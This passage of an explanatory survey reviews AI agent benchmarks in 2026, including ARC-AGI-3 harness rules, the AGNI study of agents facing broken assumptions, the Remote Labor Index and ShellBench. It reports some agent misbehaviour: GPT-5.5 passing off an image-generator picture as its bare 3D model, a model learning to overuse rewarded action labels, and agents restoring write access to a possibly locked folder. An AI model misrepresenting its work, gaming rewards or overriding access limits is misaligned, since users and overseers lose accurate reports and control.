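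Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark are still not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

Chollet's distinction is sensible because the Duke harness gave the model human knowledge about the games, while the Provider Adapter lets it keep its own thoughts, as human players can. The 99.9% is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can do, but the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. On that score, Astra's 62.7% should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. But Astra scored 37 points lower when it had to rely on its notes, so a customer who uses it in software with poor memory may get much worse results.

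### Did the developers train for the test?

Developers can make a new kind of puzzle familiar to a model by training it on many similar ones. The model can generate ARC-style puzzles, solve them, have a program check the answers and then train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. It would then have trained on many puzzles of the same kind as those in ARC's private test set, even though it had never seen the test puzzles themselves.

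ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not the developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The model had received the grids as numbers, without being told which color each number stood for. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 therefore made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

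Even so, models developed since March could have trained on games in the same format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, although the results cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

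This kind of training makes the same score less impressive by Chollet's definition, because it adds to the experience in the denominator. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a model gains during the game, so its scoring would not account for this earlier training.

ARC Prize claimed more broadly in March that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject, while human reasoning does not. The claim about people is too strong, because people also reason better about familiar subjects, as in Wason's card problem. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence against the claim about AI, unless that success came from training on similar games.

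### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver that produces a correct grid may have used a shortcut instead of the intended rule. In the puzzle above, for example, if the largest shape were also the highest one in every grid, a solver could get the right answer by keeping the highest shape.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave people and models simpler ARC-style puzzles and collected the rules they said they had used. When the grids were presented as text, the best models gave about as many correct answers as people, but their rules relied on superficial features more often. When the grids were presented as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although many of their stated rules were still the intended ones. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the rules with text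 and underestimated it with images. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may not have used the rule it stated.

*PotARCin* (2026) tests more directly whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can also use the rule in closely related ways. Shortcuts are probably less of a problem in ARC-AGI-3, because a wrong idea about the rules is likely to fail on a later level.

### How much does it cost?

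Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game if divided over 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. So although Astra is efficient in its number of actions, it is expensive to run. With the Standard harness, the run with reasoning set to "none" cost more ($49,791) than the run at maximum effort ($26,098), perhaps because the model needed more turns.

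High costs matter mainly because they limit where people can use a model, and less as evidence against its ability. They can also fall quickly, as they did for the grid puzzles.

### What do OpenAI and ARC Prize conclude?

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning its score left almost no room for improvement. The announcement quotes Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, calling the model "a meaningful step change".

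ARC Prize agrees that the result is a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of AGI, raises the worry that the ARC tests may measure skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

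ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. A player has to discover the goal, but the designers chose it in advance, and the program can always check whether the player has reached it. The rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

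## Can AI agents adapt when their surroundings change during a task?

AI agents can often adapt, but less reliably than their scores on unchanged tasks suggest. Unlike a player starting an ARC-AGI-3 game, who has to learn everything from scratch, an agent doing ordinary work starts with expectations, such as being able to save files in a certain folder, and has to notice when one of them is wrong. In a September 2026 test of seven language models, the best completed more than 70% of tasks after researchers made one of these expectations false. All seven did worse than on the original tasks, and some of the weaker ones often noticed a problem but kept using a method that could no longer work.

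### Research on open-world novelty

Researchers call an unexpected change of this kind a novelty. In 2020, the computer scientist Pat Langley described novelties as transformations of an agent's environment, for example of its structure, processes or constraints. In 2021, Terrance Boult and colleagues proposed a framework that also covers what the agent can observe and its internal state, as Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) explain in *NovPhy*. Whether a change counts as a novelty therefore depends on the agent. For example, a broken web browser is not a novelty for an agent that never uses a browser.

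Much of this research came from SAIL-ON, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. The program defined novelty as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). It distinguished three abilities, which amount to detecting a change, diagnosing it and revising the method.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly program that does all three explicitly. It stores the expected rents, dice probabilities and so on, compares them with what happens in the game, and updates them when they are wrong. For the dice, its method amounts to adding real rolls to a stock of imaginary ones:

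estimated chance of a six = (imaginary sixes + observed sixes) / (imaginary rolls + observed rolls)

Suppose the program starts with ten imaginary rolls of each number, and someone secretly swaps in a loaded die. If 30 of the next 60 rolls are sixes, the program's estimate of the chance of a six rises from 10/60, or 17%, to 40/120, or 33%. It then uses the new estimate to evaluate its moves. This works well for dice and rents, but the program can only detect changes in the quantities its designers chose to track.

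### Moving the slingshot

Gamage and colleagues tested 47 people and 11 programs on Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Some of the programs used hand-written rules, and others learned. After some ordinary levels, the researchers introduced one of eight changes, such as inverting gravity or making some objects magnetic.

People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first changed level. When the slingshot moved from the left of the screen to the right, people passed 97% of the later levels, while every program scored 0%. The two best learning programs failed because they aimed with a trajectory calculator that the researchers had supplied for normal conditions and that the programs could not adjust. They failed for the same reason when gravity was inverted. The best of the 11 programs in that test fired at random and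 passed 3% of levels, while people passed 92%.

The same two programs did better than people on one change, the introduction of magnetic objects, passing 75% and 72% of the later levels compared with 69% for people. But the programs were told when the change happened and had 40 changed levels to practice on, while people had to notice the change themselves and had four levels.

These programs had no knowledge beyond one game. Language models have extensive knowledge of how computers usually behave, which gives them more ways around an obstacle but also more assumptions that can be wrong.

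### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in a computer terminal, where the agent types commands and reads the output. Suppose an agent completes a task by saving a file in a folder called /workspace, assuming the folder is writable although the instructions never said so. The researchers can make the folder read-only without changing the instructions or the final test. The old method now fails, but the agent can still succeed, for example by restoring its permission to write there.

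Their software, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 to produce such changes automatically:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it is allowed to do and how the system will respond.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption, and builds the most promising ones.
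4. AGNI runs two reference solutions in the changed environment. The original one must fail and an adapted one must succeed.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show that the agent dealt with the change, and none may cheat.

The folder is already read-only when the agent starts work, so the surroundings don't change during the task. The agent expects to be able to write to the folder and discovers partway through that it can't.

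The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the changed ones. Singh and colleagues measured it for seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, running each model five times on every task.

| Collection | Seven-model average, original | Seven-model average, changed | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% | 97.0% | 74.5% |
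| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

The average gap is smallest on Terminal-Bench 2, partly because the weaker models had low scores there to begin with. GPT-OSS-120B fell by only 14.7 points, but that was more than half of its original 28.0%.

Models that scored high on the original tasks did not always score high on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%. GPT-5.4-mini's drop is a clear case of brittleness. Longer reasoning helped it a lot, since it completed only 41.5% of the changed tasks at its lowest reasoning setting.

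### What if the agent knows about the change?

Singh and colleagues also ran the changed Endless Terminals tasks with an extra line in the instructions that stated the change but not how to deal with it. They measured how much of the gap this closed:

share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) / (success on original tasks − success when not told)

For example, an agent that scores 90% on the original tasks, 60% on the changed ones and 81% when told about the change has recovered 21 of the 30 points it lost, or 70%. The actual average was 71.7%, and every model recovered at least 59%. So agents lost most of the points because they had to discover and understand the change, and far fewer because they couldn't work around it.

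Some of the remaining gap may reflect added difficulty rather than brittleness. A changed task often takes extra steps, which makes it harder for anyone, and the study has no human scores from which to estimate how much harder.

### Noticing a problem without solving it

To find out where the agents went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks. The labels show how many runs reached each stage:

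| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the method successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 noticed problems about equally often, but GPT-5.5 almost always went on to find the cause and a way around it. Grok 4.20 repeated a failed approach, or a trivial variation of it, at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such repetition, Grok's next step was another repetition 45% of the time.

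The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok ran with reasoning switched off. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and completed almost as many of these tasks as GPT-5.5, so adapting does not require long reasoning.

One task required the agent to start a server in the background. Agents usually did this with the standard command nohup, but the researchers had replaced it with a version that would not launch the server. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, started the server without nohup and passed every test. In another run, the same model kept trying nohup and failed every test.

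Psychologists use the term perseveration for a person's continuing with a response that has stopped working. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) describe a similar case in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practicing chess positions in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote sophisticated code for the board, but most often filled it with impossible positions. In one app, built by the coding agent Claude Code, it was White's turn although Black was in check. Claude Code could have tested its positions with a chess library that the app already used, but it persisted with its original approach.

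This is an anecdote with no count of attempts, and Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may not make the same mistake. They argue more broadly that models lack flexibility because people mostly change their minds in private, so training text contains little record of it.

### Agents that improvise well

The same experiments also provide good evidence that agents can improvise. GPT-5.5 completed 72% to 80% of the changed tasks, depending on the collection, without any warning of the change. AGNI had confirmed that each task's original reference solution no longer worked.

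Some individual recoveries are impressive, and a generally weaker model can occasionally adapt better than a stronger one. One task was to count the errors, warnings and information messages in a set of log files. The researchers had stored the files in a different text encoding, which put an invisible zero byte between the letters, so ordinary searches for "ERROR" found nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker model, doubted the zero counts, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and produced the correct totals. In one of its runs, GPT-5.5 also suspected the zeros were wrong, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

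In another task, a stray character in the first line of a script prevented it from starting. GPT-5.4-mini treated that line as a possible cause and got around the problem by running the script through another program that ignored the line, without ever finding the exact character.

Improvising can also be the wrong response. The study counts restoring write access to a read-only folder as a success, but in an office, somebody may have locked the folder on purpose. A good agent might then stop and ask, which counts as abstention and not as a failure to adapt. Singh and colleagues suggest further tests of whether agents respect access limits.

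### How far do the results generalize?

The average drops in performance don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use. The researchers chose tasks to span a range of difficulty, and a different mix would have given different averages. Each task also had only one planned change and a limit of 32 turns, so the results don't cover long projects in which several things go wrong at once.

GPT-5.5 helped create the changes, filtered the tasks and judged the runs, and it was also one of the models tested. It had solved every changed task at least once, which probably favors it over the other models, but the changes also targeted assumptions from its own runs. The changes mattered to the other models too, since at most 2.7% of any model's successful runs avoided the changed component.

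GPT-5.5 also rated how plausibly each change could occur in practice, and gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5. Ratings from system administrators would be more convincing.

### Training on changed environments

If agents perform badly because their training environments always behave as expected, training them in changed environments should help. Singh and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They mostly used GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the choices in its more successful attempts more likely. Each training set had 8,000 tasks. The table shows the results on Endless Terminals tasks that they withheld from training.

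| Further training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap, in points | Changed score as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| The same tasks in ordinary and changed versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary training widened the gap between success rates on unchanged and changed tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points. But the model's success rate on changed tasks was about a fifth of its rate on unchanged tasks both before and after training, which suggests that ordinary training failed to improve adaptation rather than made it worse. Training on changed environments only returned the gap to about its initial size, but success rates were much higher, and the rate on changed tasks rose to about half the rate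 on unchanged ones.

Another method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display. Training with ECHO on only ordinary tasks raised success on changed tasks to 26.3%, nearly as high as GRPO reached when trained with changed tasks. Success on the original tasks also rose, to 68.7%, which left a gap of 42.4 points, so a large gap can accompany a real improvement in handling changes.

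The researchers then had the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels on the paired tasks raised success on changed tasks to 37.9% and reduced the gap to 26.4 points. Adding rewards for desired kinds of action worked less well. One version gave extra reward when the model followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried a new fix. The model learned to use those labels far more often after failures, but the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and its success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1%.

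The gains from training on changed environments carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, where training on the paired tasks raised success on changed tasks from 2.7% to 5.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also improved on changed Endless Terminals tasks, from 24.6% to 35.5%. These results fit Mineault and colleagues' idea that flexibility is scarce in the training data, but they come from two small models and do not show how much the same training would help a leading model.

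### Ignoring a useful discovery

An agent can also fail to use a change that would help it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would probably find them. On Terminal-Bench, an earlier version of the collection above, three models found the planted file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, one command, according to the help text, "returns the complete solution to this task". GPT-OSS-120B displayed that text in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

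The file's name made little difference. On a set of programming tasks, the same model opened or ran a file called `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in only 7% of runs.

The agents probably did not avoid the solution because they suspected a trap or considered it cheating. A second model read their written reasoning and found no case in which an agent gave suspicion as its reason, and only a few in which an agent preferred its own approach. Usually the agents did not mention the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it. The agents were able to use the file. When instructed to run it, GPT-OSS-120B did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%.

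Ignoring an unrequested answer is weaker evidence of brittleness than failing after a tool breaks, because the agent can still complete the task normally. Engländer and colleagues also did not test people, and a conscientious employee might leave a file containing the answer alone too. The models they tested were not the strongest of 2026. But GPT-OSS-120B was also among the worst at adapting in Singh and colleagues' tests, where it had to respond to the change to succeed.

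Engländer and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on examples in which every result fits the plan, so that models learn to look up only what they expect. More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's use of the planted file on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. With a dedicated file-editing tool, the model solved more of the programming tasks (50.9% instead of 46.9%) but used the planted solution in fewer runs (11.3% instead of 17.4%). Three attempts to train models to investigate surprises failed, including one that removed files and put them back during a task.

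Increasing the randomness of the model's choices made almost no difference. This supports the argument that trying more varied actions is different from investigating. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes this argument and says that a curious agent needs a model of its surroundings that it improves through experience and uses to choose its next action. It also says that current language-model agents lack such a model, which probably isn't true of all of them, given the notes and programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games.

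## How well do AI agents do real work that has no single right answer?

AI agents can do some of this work to a professional standard, but they usually fail when given a complete freelance project. In July 2026, human judges rated 15.8% of the best agent's projects as at least as good as a professional's. In November, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of attempts at shorter errands, such as choosing a restaurant for four friends.

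These figures depend heavily on who judges the work and how. A program could check the agents' results in the last section, but not whether a client would be happy with a logo.

### Why is such work hard to score?

Clients have standards they don't write down. In one freelance project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of its emerald-cut one. A jeweler knows without being told that the prongs holding the stone should look finely made. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 designed a much better ring than earlier models did, but gave it crude, rounded prongs that looked unprofessional.

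A task may also have several acceptable results. Two good designers would make different rings, so a judge can't grade a ring by comparing it with a single correct answer.

The judge also has to inspect the product closely. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual model was bare and misshapen.

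One common solution is a rubric, a list of requirements that the judge marks as met or not met. A rubric allows for different answers, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that work could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Another solution is to have experts choose between a model's work and a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a test that uses this method and covers 44 occupations. Experts can then apply unwritten standards, but each comparison takes their time.

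### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an agent completes a freelance project well enough for a paying client to accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, built it with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers. Most of the 240 projects are past work they bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace.

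Each project has a written brief, any files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, audio, data analysis and games. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that the majority judges acceptable.

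The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. When almost all the work is bad, judges can agree by rejecting nearly everything. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 0.97² + 0.03² = 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that judges comparing two agents' work on the same project preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases, and that Mazeika and colleagues rechecked all the work the judges had accepted.

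| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best score rose sixfold in about nine months, and these results predate GPT-6 Astra. Small differences in score mean little. In October 2025, for example, Manus led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by one project.

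Some of the rise may come from higher spending limits and better tools. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, lists a limit of $30 per project for the original tests. In July 2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized their work until it accepted the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar setups, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence that the model itself improved.

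The leaderboard also has no entry for a second professional doing the same projects. Clients would presumably reject some human work too, so it is unclear what a perfect score would mean.

### What went wrong in the freelance projects?

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations in 2025. Some of the work had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of agents' work | Example |
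|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, or files in an unusable format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from each angle |

Poor perception probably explains many of these failures. If an agent can't see that a house has changed between two pictures, it can't correct the mistake. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own work, particularly in architecture, games and web development, where checking means looking at the product and trying it out.

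Limited tools explain other failures. The agents' video generator, Veo 3, made clips of about eight seconds, which may be why one video was so short. A resourceful worker might have joined several clips or animated the video in code, so this failure could also show some inflexibility.

But extra tools help an agent only if it can use them. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it could also operate programs on a screen. The difference is only two projects, but there is no sign that screen access helped.

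Unclear briefs were probably a smaller problem, because the professional who had done the work supplied the brief and the researchers checked that it contained enough information. They also excluded projects that required talking to the client. This makes the test fairer, but it means the test doesn't cover finding out what the client wants, which is a part of freelance work that calls for flexibility.

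The RLI is better evidence of limited ability than of brittleness, because it doesn't pair ordinary projects with slightly altered ones. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture isn't a clear case of inflexibility either, because the agent found another way to produce a good picture, although the picture didn't accurately show the client the 3D model.

The agents also succeeded mostly at certain kinds of work. In 2025 these included making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts. By July 2026, newer models were drawing more accurate floor plans and making smoother animations. But the Center for AI Safety says none of the three Fable 5 projects it shows as examples would be acceptable as finished work.

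### Do longer projects fail more often?

Researchers often summarize an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes people. This assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. For example, if an agent had a 5% chance of making a mistake that ruins the project in each hour's worth of human work, it would complete 95% of one-hour projects, 60% of ten-hour projects (0.95¹⁰) and 13% of forty-hour projects.

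In the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found instead that an agent's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for the job increased. Agents still could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it. They could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

This is evidence against the idea that agents fail mainly because small mistakes accumulate over a long job. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, which fits the explanation that agents perceive poorly and struggle to operate professional software. The evidence is limited, though, because even Fable 5 had only 38 successes across projects of different lengths, and the professionals reported their own working times.

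The finding means that a time horizon from programming is not a reliable way to predict how an agent will do at architecture or animation. Time horizons may still be useful for programming itself, where the Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI.

### An automated judge that was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the judges with an agent. This agent opened both pieces of work in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its threshold for acceptance until it matched human judges on four earlier agents, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%. Then they tried it on two newer models:

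| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15. Even if the 43 included all 15 that people accepted, the judge would have wrongly accepted about 28, or nearly two-thirds of the 43.

The judge was reliable only on work like the examples used to set its threshold. Older agents often produced obviously bad work, which even a lenient judge could reject. Newer agents produce work that looks better but may have faults that show up only when someone opens and examines the files. The judge's failure under this distribution shift is an example of brittleness. The Center for AI Safety adds that an AI judge tends to share the weaknesses of the agents it grades, since both have trouble operating professional software.

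The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It can therefore help compare models, but it doesn't show how often clients would accept the work.

### Everyday errands with messy files

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as arranging an appointment or checking a bill. They started with more than 10 million requests people had made to personal AI assistants, grouped similar ones and had a model write a typical scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers turned scenarios into tasks by inventing a user's files, including emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages. The median task has 188 files, and some are irrelevant, outdated or misleading.

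In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant where Zainab and three friends can have dinner that night:

- A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private event.
- Baan Thai has a table, but at its Battersea branch, which is too far away. The nearer branch can't accommodate the friends' allergies.
- Cicoria costs £38 a person, which looks affordable, but a 13.5% service charge brings it to about £43. The group usually spends £35 to £38.
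- Kesar Kitchen has confirmed a booking that takes account of the allergies, and Zainab has a voucher for it.

The agents did this very well. They chose Kesar Kitchen in 522 of 531 attempts (98%), even though an outdated page and two branches with the same name might have misled a brittle system.

But only 152 attempts passed, because a judge also checked whether the answer named the right files. Zainab had asked for "the exact files" behind the decision on budget and timing, and the rubric required five. In 331 attempts, the agent met every other requirement but didn't name all five files, and these attempts got the same score as one that sent the group to a closed restaurant.

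This failure was mainly due to an unclear brief. Zainab asked for the decisive files, and a sensible person might have thought three were decisive. The harness also affected whether agents listed their sources. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts with one harness, but in one of nine with another.

### Do failures happen at random?

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score on ShellBench across the five harnesses. Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%) were close behind, and GPT-6 Luna had the lowest, 18.8%. Each agent tried each task three times with the same harness and reasoning setting, so the results show whether failures were random. If Astra had a 62.5% chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.375³) and about a 24% chance of succeeding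 all three times (0.625³).

| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Actual | With equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one success in three | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| Three successes in three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra was far more consistent than this model predicts. It succeeded all three times in about half of cases, failed all three times in a quarter, and had mixed results in the rest. Its failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, or in particular combinations of task, harness and reasoning setting, so trying again would often not help.

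Some of this clustering comes from the scoring. Koc and colleagues rescored the work without the requirements about naming sources and handling outdated information, and Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. So about a third of its failures came only from those requirements. Some of these requirements matter to users, since an agent that relies on an old train timetable could make someone miss a train. Others only require the agent to say that a file is out of date, even when it has correctly ignored that file.

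Longer reasoning helped the weaker models more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 48.9% at its highest, while Astra rose from 60.1% to 64.3%. Sonnet could therefore have avoided many of its failures at the low setting by reasoning longer, without new tools or a clearer request.

### Errors that matter and errors of silence

ShellBench also checks whether agents avoid harmful steps, such as revealing private information. Among attempts that met every requirement for a correct answer, 9.9% failed one of these safety requirements. In one task, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose a time for a clinic appointment but must not mention the entry in its reply, an instruction few users would think to give.

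In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. This is a more serious failure than leaving out a file name, and an unclear brief doesn't explain it, since nobody wants to pay a bill twice. The information was in the files, so the agents didn't need a new tool or better image recognition. They may have relied on a plausible record without checking it against the others, which would be a form of inflexibility, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

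In the tasks that Koc and colleagues plan to release, agents most often failed the requirement to arrange cover for a child's school pickup, which nearly 80% of attempts did not meet. That figure includes both answers with a bad plan for the pickup and answers that didn't mention it.

A few failures had more to do with the harness than the task. Gemini 4 Carbon left no files in about 13% of its attempts with two of the harnesses, but in no more than about 1% with the other three. The model could clearly save a file, so the likely cause is a poor fit between model and harness.

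Otherwise, the harness made little difference on average, with scores for the five harnesses ranging from 42.9% to 45.2%. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points. One possible reason for the difference is that most ShellBench tasks take only a few minutes, so the agent has less to remember.

### How far can ShellBench be trusted?

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, also judged 90 of the 100 tasks. Human reviewers agreed with 89.9% of the 278 verdicts on which they had a clear opinion. They overturned 16 of the judge's 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. The median task requires seven or eight passes, so one mistaken fail can cause a good answer to be rejected. When the judge graded the same 40 submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

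These checks are reassuring about verdicts on single requirements, but nobody checked verdicts on whole tasks in the same way. ShellBench's judging is easier than the RLI's, though, because it mostly involves reading text and answering narrow questions, such as whether a note names a certain restaurant, rather than deciding whether a ring looks professional.

Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and several of his co-authors help maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses they tested. OpenClaw came first by only 0.01 percentage points, and it fell to fourth when the team dropped the requirements about sources and outdated information. The team reported both results, and neither is a good reason to prefer one harness over another.

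The scores don't show how often agents fail at everyday tasks in general, because reviewers considered difficulty when they selected the tasks, judging it from trial runs by two of the models. Koc and colleagues also did not report how well people do on the same tasks, and people might make some of the same mistakes, such as forgetting to name a file.

AutomationBench avoids the mistakes of an AI judge by using a program to check the final state of each task. The tasks are business workflows in simulated apps, with company rules and misleading records. OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. So agents also fail often on tasks graded without an AI judge, although this kind of grading only works because the designers decided in advance what the final state should be.

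### OpenAI's test of everyday life

OpenAI announced its own test of everyday tasks, LifeVal, on November 2, 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, a summary of news reports, says OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people on what they wanted help with. About 100 ChatGPT users then wrote tasks, described the personal information they would give the model and set the criteria for a good result. They had to show that they understood the subject, which for a financial planning task could mean having worked with a financial advisor for several years.

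This is a sensible way to handle unstated standards, because the people who want the work done also say what would satisfy them. The tasks include finding a kindergarten after a move, which requires weighing location, cost, travel time and the family's needs.

The published examples give too favorable an impression of Astra's performance. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) lists five, with scores from 90.4% for a diabetic parent's meal plan to 100% for finding a new home. Astra's overall score was 80%, so it must have scored below 80% on other tasks.

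OpenAI also says it has used LifeVal for the past year to measure and improve its models, so some of the 31-point gain could come from fitting the models to this kind of task, as with the ARC puzzles. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* points out that OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks, the scoring code or margins of error. Outsiders can't repeat the test or find out whether the remaining failures come from inflexibility, missing tools or unclear requests.

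The LifeVal score is not directly comparable to Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench. LifeVal appears to give partial credit, since a single task can score 93.1%, while ShellBench requires an agent to meet every criterion. If each task had seven independent criteria and an agent had a 94% chance of meeting each one, it would average 94% with partial credit but pass only 65% of tasks (0.94⁷) under ShellBench's rule.

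## Can AI systems produce ideas that are both new and good?

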